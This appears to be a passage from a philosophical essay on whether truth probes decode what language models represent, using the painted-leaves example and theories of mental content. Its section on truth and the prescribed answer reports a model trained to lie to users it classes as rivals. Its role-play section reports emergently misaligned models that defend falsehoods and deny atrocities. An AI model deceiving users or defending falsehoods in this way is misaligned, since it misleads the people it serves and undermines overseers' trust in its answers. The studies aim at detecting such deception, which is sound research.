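If a truth probe measures something like belief, its score for a statement should rise when the preceding text supports the statement and fall when the text contradicts it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this on two Llama 2 models and two OLMo models. They used school science questions and descriptions of pictures that the models could not see. In one example, the premise is "Four children are playing in some water" and the statement is "The children are wet." The prompt calls the premise correct or incorrect and then does the same with the statement. The researchers combined the probe's scores for both versions of the statement:

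*p* = ½ (1 + *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))

Here *x*⁺ is the activation when the prompt calls the statement correct, and *x*⁻ is the activation when it calls the statement incorrect.

In an earlier version of the paper, which uses the term "belief directions", Schouten and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with a probe made from two averages and trained on statements without premises. With no premise, the average score was 0.49 for the science questions and 0.50 for the pictures.

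| | Prompt calls the premise correct | Prompt calls the premise incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Science, premise supports the answer** | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| **Science, premise contradicts the answer** | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| **Pictures, premise supports the statement** | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| **Pictures, premise contradicts the statement** | 0.39 | 0.39 |

With the science questions, the scores changed much as one would expect evidence to change them. With the pictures, calling the premise incorrect had the same effect as calling it correct. Schouten and colleagues say a model might rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true and ignore how the prompt labels it. But a model that cannot see the picture has little basis for such an estimate, so the shared topic of children and water may be a better explanation.

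Irrelevant text also had a large effect. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with an unrelated one, the probe's score changed on average 0.79 times as much as with the real premise for the science questions, and 1.10 times as much for the pictures. With random characters, the figures were 0.68 and 0.99. Training the probe on texts with premises reduced these ratios, but only to between 0.51 and 0.73. Context therefore changed the evidence for a statement and also shifted the probe's score for unrelated reasons. It did not change the truth condition, since "The children are wet" was true only if the children in the picture were wet, whatever the premise.

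An intervention suggests that some of the effect is genuine inference. In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues pushed the activations for an affirmed premise along the truth direction towards "false". This lowered scores by up to about ten percentage points for statements the premise supported, and raised scores for statements it contradicted.

Bao and colleagues studied whether probes trained on plain statements still work when the relevant information is in a supplied passage. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", then applied them to Llama-3.1-8B as it processed answers to questions about a passage, or summaries of news articles. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They report that the probes generalized to both kinds of task,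 and that accuracy generally improved when the prompt included worked examples.

In a related test with exam questions and no passage, AUROC was almost the same whether or not three of the five worked examples had wrong answers. This can be consistent with the finding that even random characters change a probe's scores. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if irrelevant text raised every score by the same amount.

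Besides supplying evidence, a passage can change what counts as a correct answer. If it contains a mistake, the right answer to a question about the passage may be false of the world, which is why Bao and colleagues distinguish faithfulness to a passage from factual truth. On one natural view, such an answer is true if what it says holds according to the passage. This is a different truth condition, but a simple rule produces it, so it doesn't support Travis. The science questions also cannot show whether the probes track faithfulness or factual truth, because an answer that a science passage supports is usually true of the world as well.

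### Playing a character

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B assert things without believing them when they play a character, as people do. For each of 15 historical characters, including Darwin, they generated 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements that the character would have rejected, on matching topics.

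Describing a character in the prompt made Llama identify as that character in every test, but it hardly changed the truth scores. For all 15 characters, the score fell slightly less for falsehoods that the character would have believed than for other falsehoods, but the scores for the two sets stayed close together.

Some kinds of further training had a larger effect. Open Character Training teaches a model a written account of a character's voice and outlook, then trains it on self-descriptions in that character. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that develops when a model learns from a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice. The table shows the results for Llama, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

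| Training | Rise in score for falsehoods | Falsehoods defended when challenged | Falsehoods used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers written in character** | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| **Open Character Training** | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| **Emergent misalignment** | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the rise in score is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them, while the percentages cover falsehoods on 13 subjects.

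Scores and behaviour agree only loosely. After Open Character Training, Llama defended its character's false beliefs about as often as the misaligned model defended its own falsehoods, but its scores for those beliefs rose less than half as much. In models trained on in-character answers, score and behaviour are also weakly related across individual statements. These models defended about 27% of statements scoring one standard deviation above average, compared with 7% of those scoring one standard deviation below.

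"The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" has the same truth condition whether Darwin or a modern physicist says it. Putting Darwin in the prompt therefore seems to change the model's attitude to the sentence, or only its way of talking, but not the truth condition. Other old statements would be harder to classify. A sailor who called whales fish may have used "fish" for anything that lives and swims in the sea. If "Whales are fish" scored higher when a model played this sailor, it could be because the sentence's truth condition had changed.

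### The angle between truth directions

If context affected what counts as true, it might turn the truth direction itself. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured this turning in four models with 3 to 12 billion weights. They instructed the model to support or refute each statement, both with and without a passage, and recorded the activation just before the model began to write.

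One of the two completions is on the side of the truth, and the other is on the side of falsehood. The truth vector *v* for a statement is the activation for the true completion minus the activation for the false one. Adarsh and colleagues compared the vector with context, *v*_c, and the vector without context, *v*_n:

angle = arccos( *v*_c · *v*_n / (‖*v*_c‖ ‖*v*_n‖) )

relative length = ‖*v*_c‖² / ‖*v*_n‖²

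For example, if *v*_n is (1, 0) and *v*_c is (1, 1), the angle is 45 degrees and the relative length is 2. (Because the formula squares the lengths, *v*_c is in fact about 1.4 times as long.)

The passages included fact-checks, film synopses, legal texts and synthetic passages that agreed or conflicted with what models had learned in training. In the early layers, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. They became most similar in the middle layers, then either stayed similar or moved apart again. The angle between them was larger when a passage conflicted with a model's stored knowledge than when it agreed.

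Irrelevant text also turned the vector. As controls, Adarsh and colleagues used random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, passages from Wikipedia and passages meant for other statements. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a conflicting passage turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees more than these controls did, while a relevant description of a company turned it 3 to 11 degrees less. In the two smallest models, relevant text differed from irrelevant text mainly in its effect on the vector's length.

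Neither measure depends on whether the statement is true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both vectors, and (−*v*_c) · (−*v*_n) = *v*_c · *v*_n, so the angle and the relative length stay the same. The angle therefore measures how context changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it. This may matter to anyone who trains a probe in one context and uses it in another, but it is not evidence that context changes truth conditions. For example, a fact-check provides evidence for or against a politician's claim but doesn't change the claim's truth condition.

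### Truth and the prescribed answer

A probe can also detect the answer that the prompt calls for instead of the truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game. The prompt states a secret value, such as an access flag set to 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. It replies with a single letter, and each prompt reassigns the letters to the values, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting which letter the model will write.

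Suppose researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true value and the prescribed answer are always the same there, so nothing in the data determines which of them the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the true value and the prescribed answer are always opposite. If the probe scores one conversation 0.2 when the flag is 1 and another 0.8 when the flag is 0, it has ranked them in the wrong order for truth but in the right order for the prescribed answer. It follows that, with rivals:

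AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for deceiving rivals until it did so every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, using activations from the same layer, had an AUROC of 1.000, which suggests that the model still represented the truth.

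The better probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. Since the prompt states the value, the probe may only be picking up a stored copy of it, which the model may not use. In another version of the game, the model has to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation was no better than chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B, but it reached 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, though no model deceived rivals reliably in that version.

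Training a new probe for each context also makes it unclear whether a change in the results comes from the model or the probe. Jayabahu tested 14 instructions about deceiving rivals on Llama-3.1-8B, without changing the network. With rivals, AUROCs for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when each instruction had its own probe, but from 0.875 to 1.000 with a single probe trained under one other instruction. Most of the apparent effect of context therefore came from changing the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues also retrained their probes after each kind of training, but they checked their emergent misalignment result with the original probe and found a rise at least as large.

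A fixed probe is not always the better choice. Jayabahu trained one on stated values, and its score fell to 0.282 when he applied it to the game with the queues.

The sentence about the flag has the same truth condition in every version of the game. The user's identity changes which answer the model should give, and the choice of training conversations changes what the probe's score measures.

### A painted-leaves test for models

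None of these experiments keeps a sentence and the facts it describes fixed while varying only the purpose for which someone uses it. A brief search of preprints found no experiment on language models that does, but it did not cover philosophy journals. Grindrod mentions Travis's leaves example in his discussion of transformers but does not test a model on it.

*Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) comes fairly close to testing how context changes decoded truth values. It adapts an experiment with human participants in which the story about an object, such as a mop, changes in several ways. It measures the probability that GPT-3 answers yes to a question about what to call the object. However, the stories differ in more than the speaker's purpose, and the experiment examines only answers, not activations.

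*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses activations to measure how a probe's boundary between true and other statements moves when the working definition of truth changes. This doesn't test occasion-sensitivity, because it changes the labels the probe is trained on. A test of occasion-sensitivity has to keep the probe the same and change the text.

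Such a test could use two short versions of the story of Pia's painted leaves, one with the photographer and one with the botanist. Each would state what the leaves are for and end with Pia saying, "The leaves are green." Researchers would then apply a truth probe to the activation for the last word. The purpose has to come before Pia's sentence so that it can affect this activation.

Ordinary leaves that look green are also green by nature. The two standards are perfectly aliased on these leaves, so a probe's score on them doesn't show which standard it reflects. The test therefore needs leaves that meet one standard and fail the other. The table extends Travis's judgments about "The leaves are green" to four kinds of leaf.

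| Leaves | Said to the photographer | Said to the botanist |
|---|---|---|
| **Green by nature, unpainted** | true | true |
| **Russet, painted green** | true | false |
| **Green by nature, painted red** | false | true |
| **Russet, unpainted** | false | false |

Just mentioning a botanist might raise or lower the score, as unrelated premises did in Schouten and colleagues' experiment. Unpainted green leaves provide a baseline, because the sentence is true of them for both purposes. If *s* is the average score for a given purpose and kind of leaf, the effect of purpose on leaves painted green is:

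*E* = [*s*(photographer, painted green) − *s*(botanist, painted green)] − [*s*(photographer, unpainted green) − *s*(botanist, unpainted green)]

For example, scores of 0.80 and 0.30 for the painted leaves and 0.90 and 0.85 for the unpainted ones would give *E* = 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. The same calculation works for leaves painted red.

Suppose first that the probe tracks whether what Pia says is true. Occasion-sensitivity then predicts that *E* will be clearly positive for leaves painted green and clearly negative for leaves painted red. Accounts that rely on hidden variables, relative truth or enrichment predict the same, so the test could not distinguish them from Travis's account. Minimalists predict that *E* will be about 0 if the probe tracks the minimal proposition, but a probe that tracked the other things Pia says could still show an effect. If truth conditions are fixed and only acceptance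 varies with a thinker's goals, leaves painted green should score high for both purposes, unless the probe tracks acceptance.

Fodor could also accommodate a large effect by treating "The leaves are green" as an imprecise label for two vehicles with different fixed contents. Researchers would then have to look for both vehicles.

A large effect could also mean that the probe tracks usefulness. Leaves painted green are useful to the photographer but not to the botanist, so truth and usefulness vary together in the basic design. A third text could separate them by having a photographer who needs leaves that look brown. Pia's painted leaves would be useless for that picture, but it would still be true that they are green. If the score stayed high, it would reflect truth rather than usefulness.

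Researchers should train one probe on statements about unrelated subjects and use it for both purposes. If they trained a separate probe for each purpose, they could mistake a difference between the probes for an effect of context. They should also ask people to judge the same texts. Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz's participants were divided over Pia's claim to the chemist, so a model that followed human usage closely might show only a moderate effect.

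A result near 0 would be hard to interpret alone. The model might apply a single standard of greenness to both texts, or it might distinguish the two purposes in a part of the activation that the probe does not read. If we also asked the model whether Pia's claim is true, and its answers changed with the purpose while the probe's scores did not, the probe would probably be missing the distinction. The test covers only purposes that the text states or implies, since no probe could distinguish a photographer from a botanist who typed the same words.

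## Causes, training and use as what fixes content

A theory of content explains what gives a vehicle its content. In Chalmers's example, such a theory must explain why "+" means addition, perhaps by describing how people use the sign, rather than just state that it does. For internal states, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what makes a representation one of cats rather than of dogs or cat-shaped things.

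Philosophers have tried to explain a state's content by its correlations, history, structure and effects. If a researcher labels a direction "green", these facts need to be quite specific to settle its content, because the label fits both "green by nature" and "green on the surface", which differ only for unusual leaves such as painted ones.

### What a state correlates with

Fred Dretske started from natural information, which Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, describes as lawful covariation. Smoke carries information about fire because, under the relevant conditions, the two reliably occur together. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in the same way, whether or not anyone looks at them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a standard measure of this, called mutual information:

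*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, measured in bits, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows *Y*. The result of a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. A perfectly reliable witness's report reduces this to 0, so it carries 1 bit of information about the toss.

Researchers who train probes rely on correlation. If an activation pattern typically occurs when a text is about cats, they take that as a sign that the pattern represents cats. But a theory of content that used only correlation would face what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog. In poor light, a horse may cause the same state. We want to call this a mistake, but the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in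 poor light" than with "dog". If content were the best correlate, the state would never be wrong. The state also correlates with the pattern of light that the dog reflects and with the image on the retina, and correlation doesn't explain why the content is the dog rather than either of these.

For a language model, the chain of causes is longer. Someone saw a green leaf, wrote a sentence about it, and software split the sentence into tokens. The activation correlates best with the tokens, which are its nearest cause. The link from the tokens to leaves is looser, because people often write about things that are absent, past or invented, as Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

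### Two contents that agree in 99% of cases

Even if we ignore the text and consider only leaves, correlations can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 short texts, each about one leaf:

| Leaf | Texts | Green by nature | Green on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green, unpainted** | 4,950 | yes | yes |
| **Russet, unpainted** | 4,950 | no | no |
| **Russet, painted green** | 50 | no | yes |
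| **Green, painted red** | 50 | yes | no |

Suppose also that a probe's output matches "green by nature" in all 10,000 texts. If the researcher labelled the texts by how the leaves look, the probe still scores 99%, and the researcher may well conclude that the model represents surface colour. Only the 100 texts about painted leaves show that this is wrong, because on them the probe scores 0% against the surface labels and 100% against labels for "green by nature".

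Mutual information differs just as little. Half the leaves are green by either standard, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. The probe's output removes all the uncertainty about natural colour. For surface colour, it leaves −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99, or about 0.08 bits. The output therefore carries 1 bit about natural colour and about 0.92 bits about surface colour.

The difference is easy to miss. A random sample of 100 of these texts has about a 36% chance of containing no painted leaves. Real probes also make mistakes. If this one got natural colour wrong in 3% of each kind of text, it would score 97% by the natural labels and 0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01, or about 96%, by the surface labels. A few labelling errors could produce a gap of that size. The researcher should score the painted leaves separately, where the same probe gets 97% by the natural labels and 3% by the surface labels.

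Dretske originally required more than a high correlation. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he held that a signal carries the information that something is the case only if the signal makes it certain. By that standard, the probe's output carries information about natural colour and none about surface colour. But if we remove the 100 painted leaves, the output makes both properties certain, and the condition no longer separates them. Writing more texts about paint could therefore change the result without changing the model. An informational theory has to specify which cases count. Chalmers mentions the conditions of evolution or training as possibilities, which would make the state's history relevant.

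### What word associations let a probe decode

A language model only reads about the world, so an internal state that seems to represent a property of the world may instead represent which words occur together. For example, a direction that is active for places in the east may be tracking the words that people tend to use about such places, rather than their location.

Gurnee and Tegmark decoded the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2 models. They took this as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word embeddings like those of Word2vec, which give each word a single list of numbers reflecting which other words it tends to occur with. For names of several words, he averaged the lists. He also tried static lists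 for whole Wikipedia articles, so each list belonged to one place or person rather than to the words in a name.

The table compares these with the activations of two language models, for the places and people that had an article list. *R*² is the fraction of variance explained, so a probe that always predicted the average would score 0.

| | Latitude, *R*² | Longitude, *R*² | Median error for places | Year of death, *R*² |
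|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of word lists (GloVe)** | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| **List for the article** | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| **Pythia-2.8B** | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| **Llama-2-7B** | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Some of the words behind these results do not refer to longitude. The names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", while those of western places are closer to words connected with American universities.

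Llama-2-7B does better than any of the static lists, mostly because it puts more places in the right country. It also orders places within a country somewhat better, though still poorly. When Barenholtz trained probes on all continents but one and tested them on the remaining one, every representation, including Llama's, did worse than guessing the average. This would be surprising if the activations contained a single map that a probe could read off. The same method also worked for emotions in stories that never name them. Averaged word lists picked the right one of twelve emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

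Barenholtz's results show that successful decoding is not enough to establish that a language model has an internal model of the world, though he doesn't conclude that language models lack one. The results also create a dilemma for informational theories. Word associations carry information about location because people write differently about different regions. If carrying information were sufficient for representing, a fixed table of word statistics would represent where Lima is. One can either accept this consequence or take it as a reason to require more than correlation.

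Barenholtz recommends separating the rival accounts with cases where the property differs from what the words suggest, such as a place whose name suggests a different location from the one described. A text about a restaurant in Lima called Little Tokyo would be one example. Such texts separate words from the world, as the 100 painted leaves separate the two kinds of greenness.

### What training selects for

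Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed teleological theories, on which a state's content depends on its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. Similarly, a brain state might represent dogs because it helped the animal's ancestors deal with dogs. If a horse in poor light causes the state, the state is failing at its function, so we can call this a mistake.

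However, a state's history can leave open exactly what its function was. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its natural surroundings are usually flies. Neander takes the frog's visual state to represent something small, dark and moving, whereas Millikan takes it to represent food. The frog's evolutionary history fits both views, because the two contents usually went together where frogs evolved.

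For a language model, the relevant history is training. During its initial training, a model predicts the next token of a text, and its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training changes the weights so as to reduce the average loss. Suppose the 10,000 texts about leaves are training texts, and the next word always depends on a leaf's natural colour. A model that tracks natural colour might give the right word a probability of 0.5 every time. A model that tracks surface colour might do the same for the unpainted leaves but give the right word a probability of only 0.1 for the painted ones. The average losses are then:

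natural colour: −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693

surface colour: 0.99 × (−ln 0.5) + 0.01 × (−ln 0.1) ≈ 0.709

Training would favour natural colour, though only slightly. If the texts went on to describe how the leaves look in a photograph, training would favour surface colour. With texts of both kinds, the best model would track both and use whichever the continuation required.

Appealing to training improves on bare correlation, because only the cases that shaped the weights count. A test text about paint, written after training, provides evidence about what the model learned but doesn't change a state's function. But the facts about training may not support a single answer, even for someone who could inspect every training text. They also leave open whether a state represents words or the world. Tracking green leaves reduced the loss only by helping the model predict words, so a state's function might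 be just to predict the words that usually follow descriptions of green leaves. Later training can use a different test of success, such as whether a program the model writes works when a computer runs it, but probably no stage of training checks a model's answers against an actual leaf.

Donald Davidson's Swampman is the best-known objection to making content depend on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical duplicate of a man. The duplicate talks and acts like the man, but it has no evolutionary past, so on the classical theory its states have no content. The equivalent for a language model would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights exactly. Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first. But he allows functions to come from learning and feedback as well as evolution, so Swampman's states can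 acquire content as it interacts with its surroundings. This makes Shea's theory more suitable for language models, which did not evolve. His theory also implies that the random file and the trained model would differ in content when first switched on, even though they would compute the same activations for every text. An interpretability method that uses only weights and activations could not detect this difference.

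### What a state's structure mirrors

Some theories rely on how a whole set of states is arranged. A map represents a city partly because the distances between points on the paper match the distances between places. There is a structural correspondence between vehicles and things in the world if some function *f* assigns a thing to each vehicle so that whenever vehicles *a* and *b* stand in the relation *R*, *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) stand in the corresponding relation *S*.

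Williams's main example is place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. On several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal, even while the rat stands still.

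Correspondences are common, so their existence explains little. If four vehicles match four towns at the corners of a square, there are eight equally good ways to pair them, because the square can be turned or flipped in eight ways without changing any distance. Irregular structures avoid this problem, but large models create another. Landau and Keren cite a finding by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more accidental matches between activations and properties. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the similarities that others had reported between models disappeared.

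Abdou and colleagues compared activations for colour words in three older language models with a standard three-dimensional colour space. Words for similar colours tended to have similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Even a perfect match would not distinguish the two contents of "green", because a colour space represents a leaf's shade but not whether the shade comes from chlorophyll or paint. A structure that distinguished them would need other relations, such as which leaves change colour in autumn and which lose their colour in the rain.

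Williams argues that a correspondence contributes to content only if the system exploits it, meaning that the system succeeds at some task because its internal structure resembles the relevant things. He warns that a correspondence with the world, even if it is not a coincidence, may be a by-product of activations mirroring the structure of text, which in turn mirrors the structure of the world. The correspondence with text would then explain the model's behaviour. Barenholtz's results make this a serious possibility for places and dates.

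The worry is especially pressing for a model that has only ever received and produced text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to reply convincingly, but it has no way to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts. Williams still thinks it a live empirical possibility that such models represent the world, provided that some of their tasks depend on more than the text. In the leaves example, researchers could test this by shifting the model's activations for painted leaves closer to those for naturally green ones. If the model then got worse at saying which leaves would keep their colour in a rainstorm, it would have been exploiting the difference.

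### What the model does with a state

That experiment tests a state's effects, which are the source of its content according to use theories. On one such principle, a system wants an outcome, roughly, if its actions would bring that outcome about were its beliefs true. On another, a concept's content depends on the inferences a thinker draws with it.

Meng and colleagues' experiment on the language model GPT-J is an example of evidence about use. They identified a layer that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed the network so that it wrote "Rome" instead. The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower, which suggests that the change affected more than one phrase. But Chalmers notes that the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The effects of the change therefore fit neither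 the full content that the tower is in Rome nor a habit of writing "Rome" after certain words.

Chalmers finds that information explains the content of perception well but is less suited to abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. How a concept is used explains those better but often leaves their content indeterminate, so many theories now combine the two. Use can distinguish being naturally green from having a green surface. If strengthening a direction makes a model generate the claim that a leaf can photosynthesise, this supports interpreting the direction as natural colour, whereas the claim that the leaf would match a green curtain supports interpreting it as surface colour.

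But the same direction might lead the model to offer painted leaves to photographers and only naturally green ones to botanists. A contextualist would say that the direction's content varies with the occasion. A follower of Fodor would say that its content is constant, perhaps "green in one way or another", and that other states adapt its effects to the conversation. Both descriptions fit everything the model does with the direction, so deciding between them requires something besides facts about use.

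### Information, use and possible misrepresentation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines information and use in a testable form. As *Representation in large language models* reports, she proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property *Z* in a system performing a task *D*. The pattern must carry information about *Z*, the system must use this information to perform *D*, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent *Z*. Harding includes the last criterion because correct representation should explain why a system succeeds at a task, and misrepresentation should explain why it fails.

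In the leaf example, the criteria rule out some candidates but may leave both natural and surface greenness. The imaginary vehicle carries nearly the same amount of information about each. If researchers removed the information about natural colour and the model then did badly at a task, they would usually have removed most of the information about surface colour too. Either content also allows for misrepresentation. If the vehicle is active for a russet leaf painted green, that is an error if its content is natural colour but correct if its content is surface colour, so we have to know the content before we can count the errors.

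The task can help decide between natural and surface colour. Natural colour explains success and failure if *D* is to choose leaves for a chemistry study, and surface colour explains them if *D* is to choose leaves for a photograph. Yetman objects that including the task in the criteria makes attributions of content less general, and so less useful for explanation. Contextualists may see including the task as an advantage, because it has much the same role as the occasion. Either way, a researcher who reports that a vehicle represents green leaves would need to specify the task for which it does so.

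Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. His own account requires information that the system can exploit, that enables robust behaviour and that has a causal role in that behaviour. In his example, someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down and follows it consistently will get lost every time. Explaining the failure therefore requires both the representation and the procedure that uses it. Chalmers suggests that the criterion is a requirement on any good theory of content rather than something that determines what a particular state represents.

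An experiment with wrong answers shows that a model's internal states can carry information that the model does not use in its answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models short lists pairing names with tasks. After some distracting text, the model had to complete "The task for X is". In one set of 400 trials with six pairs each, a version of Pythia-1.4B from early in training gave 330 wrong answers, and the fully trained version gave 272. A probe found the correct task in 75 (23%) of the early version's errors and 225 (83%) of the fully trained version's. Guessing among the six tasks would be right 17% of the time.

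It is tempting to conclude that the model knew the answer and lost it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha show why this does not follow. Let the correct answer *Z* be 0 or 1, and suppose the model's scores for the two answers are:

score for 0 = 0

score for 1 = *Z* − 2

The score for 1 is −2 if *Z* is 0 and −1 if *Z* is 1. The score for 0 is always higher, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. But anyone who looks at the score for 1 can always work out the correct answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a probe on the last activation with a similar classifier that saw only the scores for the candidate answers. The probe did not clearly do better on the trained model's errors, but the comparison used too few training examples to rule out a small advantage.

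They also pushed activations towards the answer the probe decoded whenever it differed from the model's own. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random push of the same size. The direction can therefore influence the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the unaltered model uses it.

When a probe decodes the correct pairing but the model answers wrongly, Harding's criteria leave several possibilities. The decoded state may carry the right information, but the model fails to use it. The model may use the state badly, like a traveller holding a map upside down. Or a different state, whose content is wrong, may guide the answer. In each case, an informational theory would assign the correct pairing to the decoded state, while a use theory might assign it a different content or none. A thought log that recorded only what the probe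 decoded would list a belief that the model's answer contradicts.

### Twin Earth and narrow content

Information, training and use all involve a system's surroundings to some extent. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that they must, because internal facts alone don't determine content. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and behaves like H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, an Earth speaker's "water" refers to H₂O and her twin's to XYZ, even though the two have the same beliefs and experiences.

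Suppose engineers on each planet train a language model on the texts available there. If the texts and the training process are identical, the two models have the same weights and compute the same activations. A probe would decode "There is water in the lake" from both. If Putnam's conclusion applies to models, this sentence would be about H₂O in one case and XYZ in the other.

Chalmers's programme allows an interpreter to receive facts about a system's environment as well as the computational facts, although it is hard to specify in advance which environmental facts to include, and some may be unknown. Alternatively, a log could record only narrow content, which depends entirely on a system's internal states, and leave out wide content, which also depends on the environment. Chalmers has argued elsewhere that all mental states have both kinds of content, and he thinks narrow content may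 be enough for many of the purposes of interpretability. When environmental facts are missing, his compromise is the description "the clear liquid around here".

The replies work quite well for water, because the liquid in the rivers is a stable feature of the planet that an interpreter has to learn only once. Occasions of use change much faster. If the truth condition depends on the user's purpose, narrow content doesn't determine it, because a photographer and a botanist who type the same words for different purposes produce the same internal states in the model.

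The environmental input would therefore have to include the purpose of each conversation. A list of the substances on Earth would not help, since both users live there and mean the same leaves. Chalmers's first reply could cover this case only if the interpreter knew what the user was doing, and this is often missing from the text.

### Reference inherited from human usage

A model's words may be connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this could be enough for reference. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell a sentence about the mathematician Peano. The tracks don't refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about Peano is a false sentence, that he proved arithmetic to be incomplete (Kurt Gödel did). When Luke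 repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" does refer to Peano, even though his only belief about him is false.

Unlike the ants, Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. This matters on the view of reference that Saul Kripke and Putnam defended, on which a word's history can determine what it refers to even if a speaker is ignorant or mistaken. Speakers can also rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they use the word for whatever tree specialists call by that name. A language model has never seen an elm, but if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, its word "elm" can still refer to elms, because the strings in its training text have a history that already connects them to elms.

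Mandelkern and Linzen's argument depends on whether a model belongs to the speech community in the relevant sense, which they leave open. Gary Ostertag denies that language models have the intentions needed to use words as their community does. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the required intention can't be very sophisticated, since small children refer without thinking about speech communities. But they admit that even an implicit intention might require consciousness or a representation of oneself, which models may lack. Patrick Butlin thinks the history of words can make a chatbot's outputs refer, but not those of a bare language model. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald deny that models belong to our speech communities but still hold that the models' words refer, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training text was intelligible.

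Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to the words a model produces. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, and a vehicle in the middle of a network is not a word. One would need a further argument to show that an activation for "elm" inherits its reference from the token that caused it or from the word it helps to produce.

The history of a word also explains what names and kind terms refer to much better than it explains which standard applies. "Peano" refers to the same man whoever uses it and for whatever purpose, so one chain of uses is enough. Painters, photographers, botanists and people buying curtains have applied "green" to painted things on some occasions and refused to on others, and a model that inherits the word inherits all of these uses. If contextualists are right, each earlier use had a truth condition because it had its own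 occasion, so a new use also needs its own occasion and cannot rely on the earlier ones.

Deference to experts has the same difficulty. Tree specialists agree about elms, but it isn't clear whether the experts on "lives in" are tax inspectors, election officials or the person's friends, who would disagree about Greg and his flat in Milan. Mandelkern and Linzen mention that models may belong to many speech communities at once because their training text is so varied, which could make their reference quite indeterminate, and that the same is plausibly true of people on a smaller scale. But a person who says "Greg lives in Italy" is usually talking to someone for a reason, which narrows the choice.

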